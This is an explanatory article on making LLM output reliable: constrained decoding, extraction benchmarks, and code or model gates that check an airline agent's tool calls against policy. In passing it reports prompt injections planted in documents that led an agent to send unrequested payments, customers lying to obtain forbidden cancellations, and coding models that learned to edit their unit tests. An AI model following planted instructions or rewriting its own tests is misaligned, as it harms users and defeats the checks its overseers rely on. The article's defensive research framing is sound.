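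A decoder that blocks valid records can force a model away from the right answer. JSON allows the fields of a record in any order, but a decoder that permits every order has to track which fields the model has already written. Three required fields give 8 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves that a decoder that stores each combination as a separate state can't avoid this growth. To avoid it, earlier exact decoders for diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once, fixed the order of the fields. DConstrain's decoder instead records the fields as the model writes them. On a test of tool calls, this raised DiffusionGemma's accuracy from 37 percent with a fixed order to 82 percent.

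The frameworks have changed since Geng and colleagues tested them, and later results again depend on the schemas. *Stay Within Your Bounds* still found large gaps in August 2026, with different methods. In September, *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) reported perfect compliance for Outlines and XGrammar, but on only 14 schemas written for the test. A builder learns more from running the intended framework on the schemas it will have to enforce than from these results.

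### When a provider's guarantee lapses

Companies that host models also promise valid output, under certain conditions. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* states that constrained decoding guarantees schema compliance. OpenAI reported in 2024 that a new model scored 93 percent on its test of complex schemas with training alone and 100 percent with constrained decoding added.

The first condition is that the schema uses only supported features. For Claude models, Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* lists limits on numbers and on text length as unsupported. The refund schema's minimum of 0 is a limit on a number, so constrained decoding wouldn't prevent a refund of −240 dollars. Anthropic's Python library rewrites the developer's schema into a form the service accepts, then validates the response. The Java version rejects unsupported limits instead. Without such a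 library, a developer has to remove the minimum from the schema and check it in separate code.

According to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, a response that reaches its token limit comes back as incomplete JSON even when structured output is switched on. This is usually easy to notice because the missing closing brace makes the parser fail. But a tool that repairs broken JSON can hide the error. If the amount is the last field and the output for a $240 refund stops after `"amount": 24`, the tool adds a brace and produces a valid record of a $24 refund.

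Finally, the model may refuse the request. OpenAI returns a refusal in a separate field, so code can recognise it. The developer's code should check for a refusal and check why generation stopped before it parses the output. In 2024, OpenAI's schema guarantee also excluded responses in which the model made several tool calls at once.

Even when the guarantee holds, a strict schema can lead a model to invent a value. If "amount" has to be a number and the documents contain no amount, the model must still write one. The schema can allow an empty value instead, like the "no source" option for citations. One of OpenAI's example schemas does this for due dates that the meeting notes don't mention.

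### Valid records with wrong values

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured how often valid records are also correct. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the answer with a reference answer that people had checked. The main score is the share of values that match exactly:

| Source of the text | Best model | Records that fit the schema | Values exactly right |
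|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% |
| Images of documents | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% |
| Audio of meetings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% |

All models received transcripts, even for images and audio, so their errors came from extracting the wrong values, not from misreading a scan or mishearing a speaker. The participants in one meeting set a product's target age at 15 to 35 years, but a model wrote "25 to 35", an error no schema would catch. On the Wikipedia questions, GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema 99.97 percent of the time, yet fewer than half of its records were correct in every field.

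The scoring is harsh, which makes the audio result look worse than it is. "United States" counts as wrong if the reference has "American", a list in a different order loses most of its points, and a record that breaks the schema scores zero for every value. With partial credit for matching words, Gemini's audio score nearly doubles to 46 percent. Most models also ran with reasoning switched off, and the test included none of the current frontier models. Singh and colleagues work for JigsawStack, which makes Interfaze-Beta, the model that came sixth overall, so they had a stake in the test's design. However, the gap between valid output and correct values appears for every model.

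The main test put the schema in the prompt without enforcing it. Singh and colleagues repeated the audio part for three models with the provider enforcing the schema. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved slightly, from 23.7 to 27.0 percent of values. GPT-5.4 went from 18.0 to 17.3 percent, and the share of its records that fitted the schema fell from 87 to 81 percent. The output limit of 2,048 tokens may have cut off some of the longer records.

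Chavan's test used five small models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The content score covers the values in extraction tasks and the choice of tools and parameters in tool calls:

| Model | Valid, unconstrained | Valid, with XGrammar | Content score, unconstrained | Content score, with XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
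| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.9% | 100% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Constrained decoding also improved content, because some errors were only in the format. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, and the mask forced them to write numbers, which were correct. There were only 14 tasks, though, so each one changes the validity rate by 7 percentage points.

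The remaining errors were different. One task asked for a web search followed by an email. Qwen3 0.6B requested only the search, with or without constraints, and the schema accepted this because its minimum was one call. A minimum of two would have produced a second call, but not necessarily a useful one. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls with all the parameters and got full marks, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Text fields like this one can contain almost anything without making the record invalid.

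Training can correct errors that constrained decoding can't. *STAGE* (2026) trained a model to produce JSON from source texts, which raised the share of correct values by 22 percentage points. Constrained decoding improved the structure of the original model's output but not its values, and it made the trained model's values slightly worse.

### Do constraints harm reasoning?

Developers have suspected for years that models reason worse when they have to answer in JSON. This is hard to test because switching to JSON usually means adding format instructions to the prompt and enforcing the format in the decoder at the same time.

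Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. They gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic, first with no format requested, then with a prompt asking for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and finally with the same prompt and constrained decoding. Across the six open-weight models, requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it by another 1.6. Accuracy dropped significantly in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of these the drop was already significant with the prompt alone.

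A likely reason is that models reason more briefly when they write in a format. Seventy-one percent of the formatted answers were shorter than the free-form ones. Correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most, in either direction.

Asking for a format did not reduce the average accuracy of three of the four commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. The fourth, GPT-5 nano, did lose accuracy, and it was the oldest of the four. But when the decoder forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, its mathematics score fell by 59 points, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." It did not have this problem with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it for structured output only in that format.

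Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and prove that masking can't make a correct answer less likely, under certain conditions. The proof is short. Let *y* be the correct answer, and let *P*(*y*) be the probability that the unconstrained model writes it after a given prompt and a given piece of reasoning. Masking divides the probability of each token by *Z*, so for an answer of *T* tokens:

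**P′(y) = P(y) ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)**

Every *Z* is a sum of probabilities, so it is at most 1, and dividing by it can't make the result smaller. In the currency example, masking raised the probability of "USD" from 0.60 to 0.86. If the mask removes nothing at any step, the probability stays the same.

The most important condition is that the correct answer fits the schema. If the airline's list lacks the right fare, masking rules out the only correct record. Nguyen and colleagues give a subtler case, in which the evaluation accepts JSON inside a Markdown code fence but the schema doesn't, so the mask blocks answers that would have counted as correct. The prompt and the reasoning also have to be the same with and without the mask, so the proof doesn't cover a constraint that shapes the reasoning.

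The proof also compares masking with a single free attempt, in which an invalid answer counts as wrong. If the correct fare in the earlier example is "Flex", masking does no worse than a free attempt, since both are right 10 percent of the time, but it does much worse than rejection, which is right 53 percent of the time.

The experiments agree with the proof. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names. Nguyen and colleagues compared free output, output with the JSON format enforced, and output that also had to contain exactly four letters. They did this once with the reasoning inside a JSON field and once with free reasoning followed by a short JSON answer:

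| Model | JSON throughout: free | Format enforced | Four letters enforced | Free reasoning first: free | Format enforced | Four letters enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.6% | 75.6% | 79.6% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 23.1% | 86.7% | 88.9% | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 90.4% | 92.7% | 93.3% | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

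Enforcing the format never lowered any model's average accuracy on this task, but the larger gains need careful interpretation. On a set of arithmetic problems, Gemma 2 9B went from 0 to 86.7 percent, but only 0.2 percent of its unconstrained answers had parsed, so most of that gain came from formatting. A few lines of code to strip the code fence might have achieved much of it. The four-letter rule did more than fix formatting, because it encodes a fact about the answer. An airline could similarly limit the refund to what the customer paid, if its framework supports limits on numbers.

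The two studies seem to disagree about the decoder, since one found a small loss and the other found only gains. Differences in scoring explain at least part of this. Lee and colleagues wanted to measure reasoning separately from formatting, so they tried to extract answers that didn't parse. They therefore counted correct answers in the wrong format, a case the proof excludes. Nguyen and colleagues counted such answers as wrong. Both studies found that many open-weight models reason worse when the prompt asks for a specific format.

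In Ray's tests of three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, enforcing a schema raised the share of valid output from 61.5 to 100 percent but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7 to 11.0 percent. Much of that loss disappears if only valid records count, since the unconstrained models then got 12.0 percent right. Ray's calendar test is more troubling because Qwen2.5 1.5B wrote valid entries every time with or without enforcement, yet enforcement lowered the share with the right details from 91.5 to 48.0 percent. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

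Masking alone can't explain this. If the free output is always valid, a mask that allows everything the schema allows has almost nothing to remove, and the results should be nearly identical. Either the prompts differed, or the decoder was stricter than the schema, for example by imposing a field order the model wouldn't have chosen. Ray measures the model, prompt, decoder and schema as one system, so the experiment can't separate these causes. The result is still a good reason to compare both modes on real tasks before turning enforcement on, because all the wrong meetings would have passed validation.

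### Reasoning first, formatting second

Lee, Nguyen and Ray recommend letting the model work out the answer before requiring it to follow a format. Several methods do this, and they differ in the resources they need.

The easiest way to let the model reason is to add a text field for reasoning to the schema, as OpenAI suggested in 2024. The field has to come before the answer, because the model can't use reasoning it hasn't written yet, so a decoder that fixes the order of the fields is useful. But the model is still reasoning inside JSON, which can greatly reduce accuracy. In the table of last-letter results, Llama 3 8B got 2 percent right this way, compared with 71 percent when it reasoned freely first.

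A model with a built-in reasoning mode can think before it starts the record. Of Lee and colleagues' 72 comparisons, 43 showed a significant improvement with this mode on and 11 showed a significant decline. If a model has no such mode, software can let it write freely and begin masking only when it reaches the answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that this added fewer than 15 tokens.

The last option is to have the model convert its finished answer into JSON in a second call. Lee and colleagues found this the safest method, significantly better in 42 comparisons and worse in only 2, but it roughly doubles the number of tokens. In a small test by Ray, accuracy was 40.7 percent when the model reasoned first and formatted its answer afterwards, compared with 26.8 percent when the schema allowed only an answer.

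Whether the airline's model should work in free text before filling in the record depends on the model and the task. A recent commercial model that copies a booking code and an amount into three fields probably does not need this step. A small model that has to work out a partial refund from the fare rules should do the calculation in free text first. It can still make a mistake when it copies the result into the record, but code can catch that by comparing the amount in the record with the final amount in the text.

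## Checking tool calls before they run

A proposed tool call is also structured output, so a schema can ensure that `cancel_reservation` comes with a six-character booking code. The schema can't show that the booking exists, that it belongs to this customer or that the fare rules allow her to cancel it. Checking these conditions is more urgent for a tool call than for the refund record, because staff can correct a wrong record later, but the airline may resell a cancelled seat within minutes.

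### Five questions about a call

The order of the checks matters because most of them rely on an earlier one. For example, code can't look up the owner of a booking that doesn't exist.

1. **Does the tool exist?** The code looks for the name in the list of tools. A call to `refund_customer` fails if the airline has no such tool.
2. **Do the arguments fit the schema?** This is the same validation as for any other record.
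3. **Do the identifiers refer to real records?** "K7Q2MX" fits the pattern for a booking code whether or not anyone has made that booking, so the code has to look it up.
4. **May this user take this action?** The code compares the booking's owner with the customer who has logged in. It has to take her identity from the login and not from the conversation, where she could claim to be anyone.
5. **Do the rules allow the action now?** The answer depends on the state of the booking, such as its fare and whether the flight has left.

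Conventional booking software checks all five. Problems arise when a developer relies on the model's instructions to enforce the last two. Baracaldo recommends writing access rules in a formal policy language, such as XACML, and enforcing them at points that the agent can't bypass.

### A gate for cancellations

Reddy and colleagues write a gate as a function:

**g(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject**

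A gate only reads data and never calls a model. When a gate rejects a call, the model receives the reason instead of the tool's result, so it can try something else. If there are several gates, the first rejection blocks the call.

Their cancellation gate applies rules about the fare, the time since booking, insurance and flights already taken. A simple version for the airline assistant could look like this:

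```
function cancellation_gate(tool, args, db):
    if tool != "cancel_reservation":
        return ALLOW
    booking = db.find_booking(args.booking)
    if booking is missing:
        return REJECT("No such booking")
    if any flight in booking has departed:
        return REJECT("Part of the trip is already over")
    if db.time_now - booking.created <= 24 hours:
        return ALLOW
    if booking.fare == "Flex":
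        return ALLOW
    if booking.has_insurance:
        return ALLOW
    return REJECT("This fare allows no cancellation after 24 hours")
```

The customer who booked this morning passes at the 24-hour line. If that line came before the one about departures, someone who booked last night and flew this morning could cancel a flight she had already taken. The insurance line allows too many cancellations, because travel insurance usually covers only certain reasons, such as illness. The database records whether a customer has insurance but not why she wants to cancel, so this gate would let an insured customer cancel just because she changed her mind.

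### Silent violations on an airline benchmark

Reddy and colleagues tested four gates on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. One model plays the agent, a second model plays the customer, and code checks whether the database ends up in the right state. The agent's instructions include the airline's policy, but the tools don't enforce it.

The main agent, a small 2024 model called gpt-4o-mini, attempted each of the 50 tasks five times. In 78 percent of its failures, the database was wrong but no tool had returned an error. These failures include silent policy violations, in which a tool carries out an action that the policy forbids. Retrying doesn't help much, since nothing in the transcript shows which attempts failed.

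Besides the cancellation gate, there was one for baggage allowances and one that kept the number of passengers fixed. The fourth blocked changes to any record that the agent hadn't read first. Together they raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points, and the gain was almost the same with new random seeds:

| Agent | Attempts per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates | Gain in points (95% interval) |
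|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| gpt-4o-mini, new seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks where a gate rejected something. In those tasks, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. In the other 24 it rose from 46.7 to 51.7 percent, which could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26 percent of tasks on all five attempts, up from 8 percent.

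The result for gpt-5.2 is weaker evidence, because nobody has replicated it and the interval nearly includes zero. But the gates rejected calls in 43 of its 250 attempts, so this stronger model still proposed actions that the gates' rules forbid.

In one task, the customer lies about when she booked in order to get a cancellation. The gate reads the booking time from the database, so the lie has no effect. With gates, gpt-4o-mini and the larger gpt-4.1 solved the task in all 16 attempts, compared with at most 1 in 16 without them. Rejecting a call doesn't always lead the model to solve the task, though. In another task, the same gate repeatedly rejected gpt-4o-mini's calls, and the model failed all five attempts.

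Two further tests show where gates are unnecessary. In the retail part of τ²-bench, the tools already enforce many of the rules and return an error when the agent breaks one. With gates added to eight retail tasks, the success rate fell from 62.5 to 57.8 percent. The drop could be chance, though a bug in one gate explains most of it. On BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, a gate that checked calls against the tool schemas rejected nothing in 200 tasks. Reddy and colleagues conclude that developers should skip gates that repeat a tool's own checks, or build the policy into the tool.

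### Auditing the gates

A higher success rate doesn't mean that every gate works. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution, and counted a block as right if the solution doesn't include that call. They audited five gates, one of which they had left out of the main test:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Blocked rightly | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 | 100% |
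| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Basic economy fares (not in the main test) | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The baggage gate blocked 40 changes that the agent should have made. Removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate by 2 points, while removing any other gate raised it by 3 to 6 points, although differences this small may be noise. An airline could run the same audit on its own logs before it lets a new gate block anything.

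The replication used new seeds but the same 50 tasks, so it doesn't show how the gates would handle unfamiliar requests. Part of the gain may come from the reason given with each rejection, which the agent can use to work out what to do differently. Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked just as well.

### Turning a written policy into rules

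Someone has to write the gates and rewrite them whenever the policy changes. This is slow, and people make mistakes, as the baggage gate shows. The alternative is to have a model translate the policy once, then check the translation before using it.

*NOMOS* describes a compiler that does this in four steps:

1. **Split.** Code divides the policy into clauses.
2. **Extract.** A model turns each clause into rules, choosing the conditions from a fixed list. It does this five times, and later only rules with a majority survive.
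3. **Check.** Code compares each rule with the names and arguments of the tools, then repairs or rejects the rules that can't work.
4. **Save.** Code stores each surviving rule with the policy sentence it enforces.

People still have to write the list of conditions, 34 of them for the airline, retail and telecom policies in τ²-bench.

The third step was essential. Of the rules the model proposed, 37 percent of the 79 for the airline and 13 percent of the 53 for retail had a structural defect. For example, the retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that look customers up, until the agent had identified the customer, so no conversation could have got past it. In a separate run without any checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never have worked.

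Some rules run without errors but enforce the opposite of the policy. Under the telecom policy, agents must check that a bill is overdue before they send a payment request. The rule compiled from it blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. To catch such errors, the compiler replays the rules on old conversations that ended well. The payment rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations.

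The main test used a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters as the agent, and a separate set of handwritten rules to measure the share of its database changes that broke the policy. The compiled gate reduced this share from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for retail. The airline agent also made only a third as many changes, because the gate refused 226 attempts, but its success rate rose from 39.2 to 47.6 percent. This gain could be due to chance, but the improvement in completing the same task two, three or four times in a row was statistically significant. Retail success didn't change significantly.

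Some of the remaining errors arose in translating the policies into rules. Of the 40 retail violations that got through, 21 broke two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules, one of which governs where a refund may go. The airline doesn't let passengers with basic economy tickets change flights, but they may move to a better cabin on the same flights. The compiled rule refused both, so it blocked legitimate requests. The handwritten rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets couldn't reveal it.

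*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) goes further and tries to prove that the generated code is correct. A model writes the policy as a Python function, along with formal conditions that must hold before and after the function runs. It also lists ambiguities in the request, which the user can settle. The function then has to pass automatically generated tests. A program verifier then tries to prove that the function meets its conditions for every possible input, and the model revises the code if the proof fails.

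The attacks in Agent Security Bench succeeded 50 to 64 percent of the time against four undefended models, and never with VeriGuard. A language model that judged the same information directly also stopped every attack, but agents completed only 51 percent of their legitimate tasks on average with the model judge, compared with 68 percent with VeriGuard. In a test of access to hospital databases, VeriGuard classified every request correctly. On web tasks, its accuracy was 95 to 97 percent, slightly below that of the best competing system.

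It's hard to say how much the proof contributed, because the average attack success rate had already reached zero before Miculicich and colleagues added formal verification. They added the components one at a time, and the generated function alone cut the rate from 53.5 to 10.0 percent. The proof shows only that the code meets conditions that a model wrote, so a person has to check that these conditions express the policy. While the agent is working, another model reads the conversation and fills in the function's arguments. If that model picks out the wrong account number, even a verified function will check the wrong account.

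| System | Who writes the rules | How developers check them | Model calls while the agent works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | People, as code | Audit of blocked calls | None |
| *NOMOS* | A model, using a fixed list of conditions | Comparison with the tools, then replay of old conversations | None |
| Miculicich and colleagues | A model, as Python | Tests and a formal proof | To fill in the arguments |
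| Ravindran and Deochake | People, in a logic language | Labelled scenarios | None |

Compiled rules seem to work about as well as handwritten ones. On the airline tasks, the rules from the 26-billion-parameter model gave a success rate of 47.6 percent, compared with 42.8 percent for the handwritten rules and 46.4 percent for rules that a frontier model extracted. With only 50 tasks, the test could have missed a moderate difference. An airline that already has good handwritten rules has no strong reason to replace them, but compiling is attractive for a long policy that changes often.

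### Code or a model as the judge

A model can also judge each call, and it can read the whole conversation first. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, built such a verifier, which compares every proposed change with the policy and a checklist. If it blocks a call, it tells the agent which step is missing. They compared it with code that GPT-5.4 had generated using an existing library, ToolGuard. The table gives the share of the 50 airline tasks that each agent completed on all four attempts:

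| Agent | No checks | Generated code | Model verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The code made two of the three agents worse because it blocked too much. It stopped 79 percent of Sonnet's attempted changes, compared with 37 percent for the model verifier. On tasks that required a change, Sonnet's reliability fell from 50 to 19 percent.

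Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACT-Bench*, compared the same two approaches and came to a different result. Their simulated retail customers use false stories and pressure to get something that the policy forbids. An agent fails if it takes a forbidden action or doesn't reach the correct outcome. A second score gives credit for refusing an attack only to the extent that the agent also completes similar legitimate requests. These are averages over six agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6:

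| Check | Failures under attack | Refusals weighted by legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 54.7% |
| Code | 30.9% | 63.3% |
| Model verifier | 29.9% | 56.8% |

Here, code stopped nearly as many attacks as the model and did less damage to legitimate work. A likely reason is that both checks returned messages explaining why a call was blocked and what the agent could do instead. In the test by Kang and colleagues, only the model verifier did this, while the code returned a fixed error message that often led to blind retries. The two tests also used different rules. So the choice between code and a model may well matter less than the quality of the rules and error messages. Neither check came close to stopping all the attacks, since agents still failed about 30 percent of the time.

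In the *NOMOS* comparison, the model verifier, which followed PolicyGuard's design, had about the same success rate as the gate, but its extra calls made the average conversation take 37.1 seconds instead of 21.3. With a smaller local model as the verifier, the agent completed 16 percent of tasks on all five attempts, compared with 32 percent with the gate.

Models also make factual mistakes that a few lines of code would avoid. *NOMOS* used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to audit its handwritten rules. The model judged about 160 changes to the airline and retail databases and disagreed with the rules on 77. In 30 of these, the transcript showed that the model was wrong. For instance, it counted bookings made 23 hours earlier as having missed the 24-hour deadline. The rules were wrong in 3 cases, and nearly all the other disagreements were about how to interpret the policy. A newer model would probably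 make fewer of these mistakes.

The benefit of a gate also depends on how often the agent breaks the rules. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) compiled a gate from the same airline policy. It raised the success rate of an agent with 235 billion parameters from 39 to 54 percent, but made no difference to one with 35 billion, which rarely violated the policy. On another benchmark, the agent had to recognise from free text when an action was due. Enforcing a model's judgement of when to act made the smaller agent do worse on this benchmark than it did without help.

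### Facts that the database doesn't contain

Some rules depend on the conversation. The benchmark's airline policy, which *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reproduces, requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. Suppose two conversations end with the same call to cancel the same booking, but the customer said yes in only one of them. A gate that checks only the call and the database must return the same result for both conversations, so it will be wrong in one of them.

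Kang and colleagues found that 29 of the 43 requirements in the airline policy depend on the conversation or on what the agent has already looked up. Code may still be able to check them. *PROBE* (2026) describes a similar flight-booking test in which code checks 16 of the 20 policies, partly because it can also read the agent's replies. A model had to judge the other four during training, including whether the agent mentioned premium options.

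NOMOS tracks confirmations in a list of facts kept alongside the database. The facts come only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so an agent's claim that the customer has agreed doesn't change the list. The list was the gate's most important source of information, since missing confirmations accounted for 61 percent of the airline blocks and 84 percent of the retail ones.

If the agent proposes three changes and the customer clearly says "yes" once, people can disagree about whether she has approved all three. NOMOS applies each confirmation to only one attempted change, so the agent has to ask again before the next attempt, even if the first one failed. Under this reading, 66.3 percent of the undefended airline agent's changes broke the rules. If one "yes" covers everything the agent has just proposed, the figure is 36.8 percent. The airline needs to specify in its policy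 which reading applies before anyone can write the gate.

Recognising a request in free text is harder still. For some banking actions, NOMOS looks for a verb such as "update" in the customer's messages, but "Don't update my address yet" also contains that verb. A button avoids this problem because code can check exactly whether the customer clicked "Cancel booking K7Q2MX".

### Changes between the check and the action

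A gate checks a call against the current contents of the database, which can change before the tool runs. For example, a gate might allow a cancellation one second before the flight departs, and the tool might run one second after departure. Two assistants might also handle requests about the same booking. If both gates check the database before either refund is paid, both calls pass and the airline refunds the customer twice.

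The usual remedy is to put the check and the change into one database transaction with suitable locking, so that no other program can alter the booking between the two. Another is to give each record a version number, which the gate records during the check, and the tool makes the change only if the number is still the same. Both are easier when the rule is inside the tool, which is another reason to put it there. The airline benchmark can't measure this kind of error, because every simulated conversation has its own copy of the database.

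Approvals can also go out of date. If a customer agrees to a $50 change fee and the fee rises to $75 before the tool call runs, she hasn't approved the new fee. The gate should compare the fee she saw with the fee the tool will charge.

### Calls that are harmful only together

A gate that looks at one call at a time can allow every step of a harmful sequence. Suppose that a rule limits each refund to the price of the ticket. An agent could then refund a $240 ticket twice, because each call is within the limit. The gate has to use the total instead:

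**refunds already paid + new refund ≤ price of the ticket**

Harm can also come from combining different tools. Ravindran and Deochake describe an agent that reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub, an outside service. Each tool is harmless on its own and the agent is allowed to use both, but calling them in that order can put private records on GitHub. Their system, ToolGuardian, tracks earlier calls and blocks an outside transfer that follows access to sensitive data, unless the task allows it.

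Ravindran and Deochake tested their policy on 20 scenarios, 12 with a single tool call and 8 with a sequence of calls. The policy classified all 20 correctly whether it was written as logical rules, as ordinary Python code or as instructions to a language model. When they removed the rules about combinations of calls from the Python version, it still classified all 12 single calls correctly but allowed four harmful sequences. The language model classified 15 of the 20 scenarios correctly when its prompt no longer spelled out the rules. The researchers designed the scenarios together with the policy, so the perfect scores show that the rules work as intended, not that they would catch unfamiliar attacks. The sequences were also short, whereas an agent that works for hours could copy private data into a file long before sending it anywhere.

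Other policies require steps in a particular order, and an agent can break that order even when it is told which steps are done. Zhang, Kweon and Han tested agents on projects of 15 steps, most of which were to be done only once. A 235-billion-parameter agent completed 38 percent of the projects without error when it had only the conversation to go by. An accurate checklist raised this to only 55 percent, and the agent sometimes repeated a step that the list marked as done. Direct instructions at each turn raised it to 84 percent, and a gate that refused wrong steps raised it to 98 percent.

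*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) applies this idea to customer service. It turns the policy into a map of steps, and code records each request's progress. A model judges whether each step is complete, so the result isn't deterministic. The method helped most with telecom support, where 54 percent of the requirements involve a fixed order, compared with about 4 to 5 percent for airline and retail. GPT-5.4 completed 19 percent of the telecom tasks on all four attempts without help, 20 percent with PolicyGuard and 61 percent with PolicyGuide. Checking only the calls that change data did little because much of telecom troubleshooting consists of giving the customer instructions, which those checks don't cover.

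### Permitted actions that nobody requested

A call can pass every check and still not be what the user wanted. For example, a customer with bookings to Toronto and Chicago might ask to cancel the Toronto one, and the agent might cancel the Chicago one instead. Both bookings exist and belong to her, and the rules may allow her to cancel either.

*NOMOS* measured a version of this problem on simulated banking tasks, in which attackers plant instructions in documents that the agent reads. One of the compiled rules allows payments only to recipients the user has named or paid before. Without the gate, 46.5 percent of the attacks succeeded. With it, none of the 288 attacks got money to the attacker, but in eight cases the agent followed the planted instructions and paid someone the user had paid before, which the rule allows. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks.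 In one of them, the user had only asked a question, but the agent sent four payments of $10,000.

Stricter rules would stop some of these payments but also block more legitimate ones. The existing rule already blocked payment of a genuine bill because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill. In tests on other kinds of office work, where legitimate requests can look just like attacks, the gate reduced agents' task completion rate by up to 76 percentage points.

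*NOMOS* suggests tying each payment to a request for that particular payment, but does not test this. For actions that are hard to undo, the airline's code could display the exact call, such as "Cancel booking K7Q2MX, Toronto, 14 May", and run it only if the customer approves. The gate can then compare the approved arguments with those in the call, field by field. This adds a click to every cancellation, and it still relies on the customer to notice if the message says Chicago instead of Toronto.

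## Finding output that the checks do not cover

If the airline assistant adds a sentence without a citation, or calls a tool that has no gate, the customer can get a wrong answer even though every check passes. These gaps are easy to miss in normal use because no failure is reported when no check runs.

Computer security has dealt with the same problem since the early 1970s, when engineers wanted to stop people who shared a military computer from reaching each other's secrets. Their answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt to use a program, file or device with a list of what the user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

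- The system always invokes it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The related principle of complete mediation expands on the first requirement. The system has to check every access to every object, including during startup, fault recovery and maintenance. It also has to identify the source of each request reliably, and its designers have to be wary of reusing old verdicts.

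### Applying the requirements to a model

An airline meets the first requirement only if every route from the model to a customer or a tool goes through the verification layer. Besides chat replies, the model may write confirmation emails, summaries for staff, and notes for its own later use. The model's notes to itself are easy to overlook. Baracaldo lists 19 kinds of policy for AI applications, and only one applies to what an agent stores in its memory. If the assistant wrongly notes that a customer gets free changes, it may rely on the note a week later. Verdicts can also go out of date, so an airline that stores answers to common questions has to check them again whenever P-14 changes.

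The airline has to deny the model write access to the code, the reference data and the logs so that it can't tamper with the layer. This is simple for a customer-service assistant but harder for a coding agent, because the tests of its work are often in the same folder as the work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes two models that another group trained on coding tasks graded only by unit tests. Both learned to edit the test files. Running the tests from a copy that the agent can't change prevents such edits from affecting the results.

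The cancellation gate is short enough for a person to read every line and test every branch. But the layer also includes the parser that extracts citations, the code that normalises text and the queries that fetch a booking, and a bug in any of these can let faulty output through. If messages from one internal program skip the checks, that program also becomes part of the layer and needs the same scrutiny. Nobody can test a model judge completely, so it can't meet this requirement.

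### Claims without a citation

The rule "every citation must be valid" has an awkward property. Write *C* for the set of citations that the code finds in an answer, and *D* for the list of supplied documents:

**pass if every citation in C is also in D**

If *C* is empty, the condition holds automatically, so an answer can pass because it cites nothing or because the parser didn't recognise its citations. The code should report how many citations it checked as well as the verdict, and treat "0 of 0 valid" as a failure when the answer needs a source.

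An answer can meet a minimum number of citations and still contain uncited claims. Claude's citation feature makes these easier to find because it splits the response into text blocks, each with or without citations. In a sample response from Anthropic, the uncited blocks are harmless connecting phrases such as "According to the document,". But a block that promised the customer her money within seven days could also lack citations. A simple rule might flag any uncited block that contains a digit or more than five words. On Anthropic's sample, it would raise one false alarm, for a block that introduces information from page 5.

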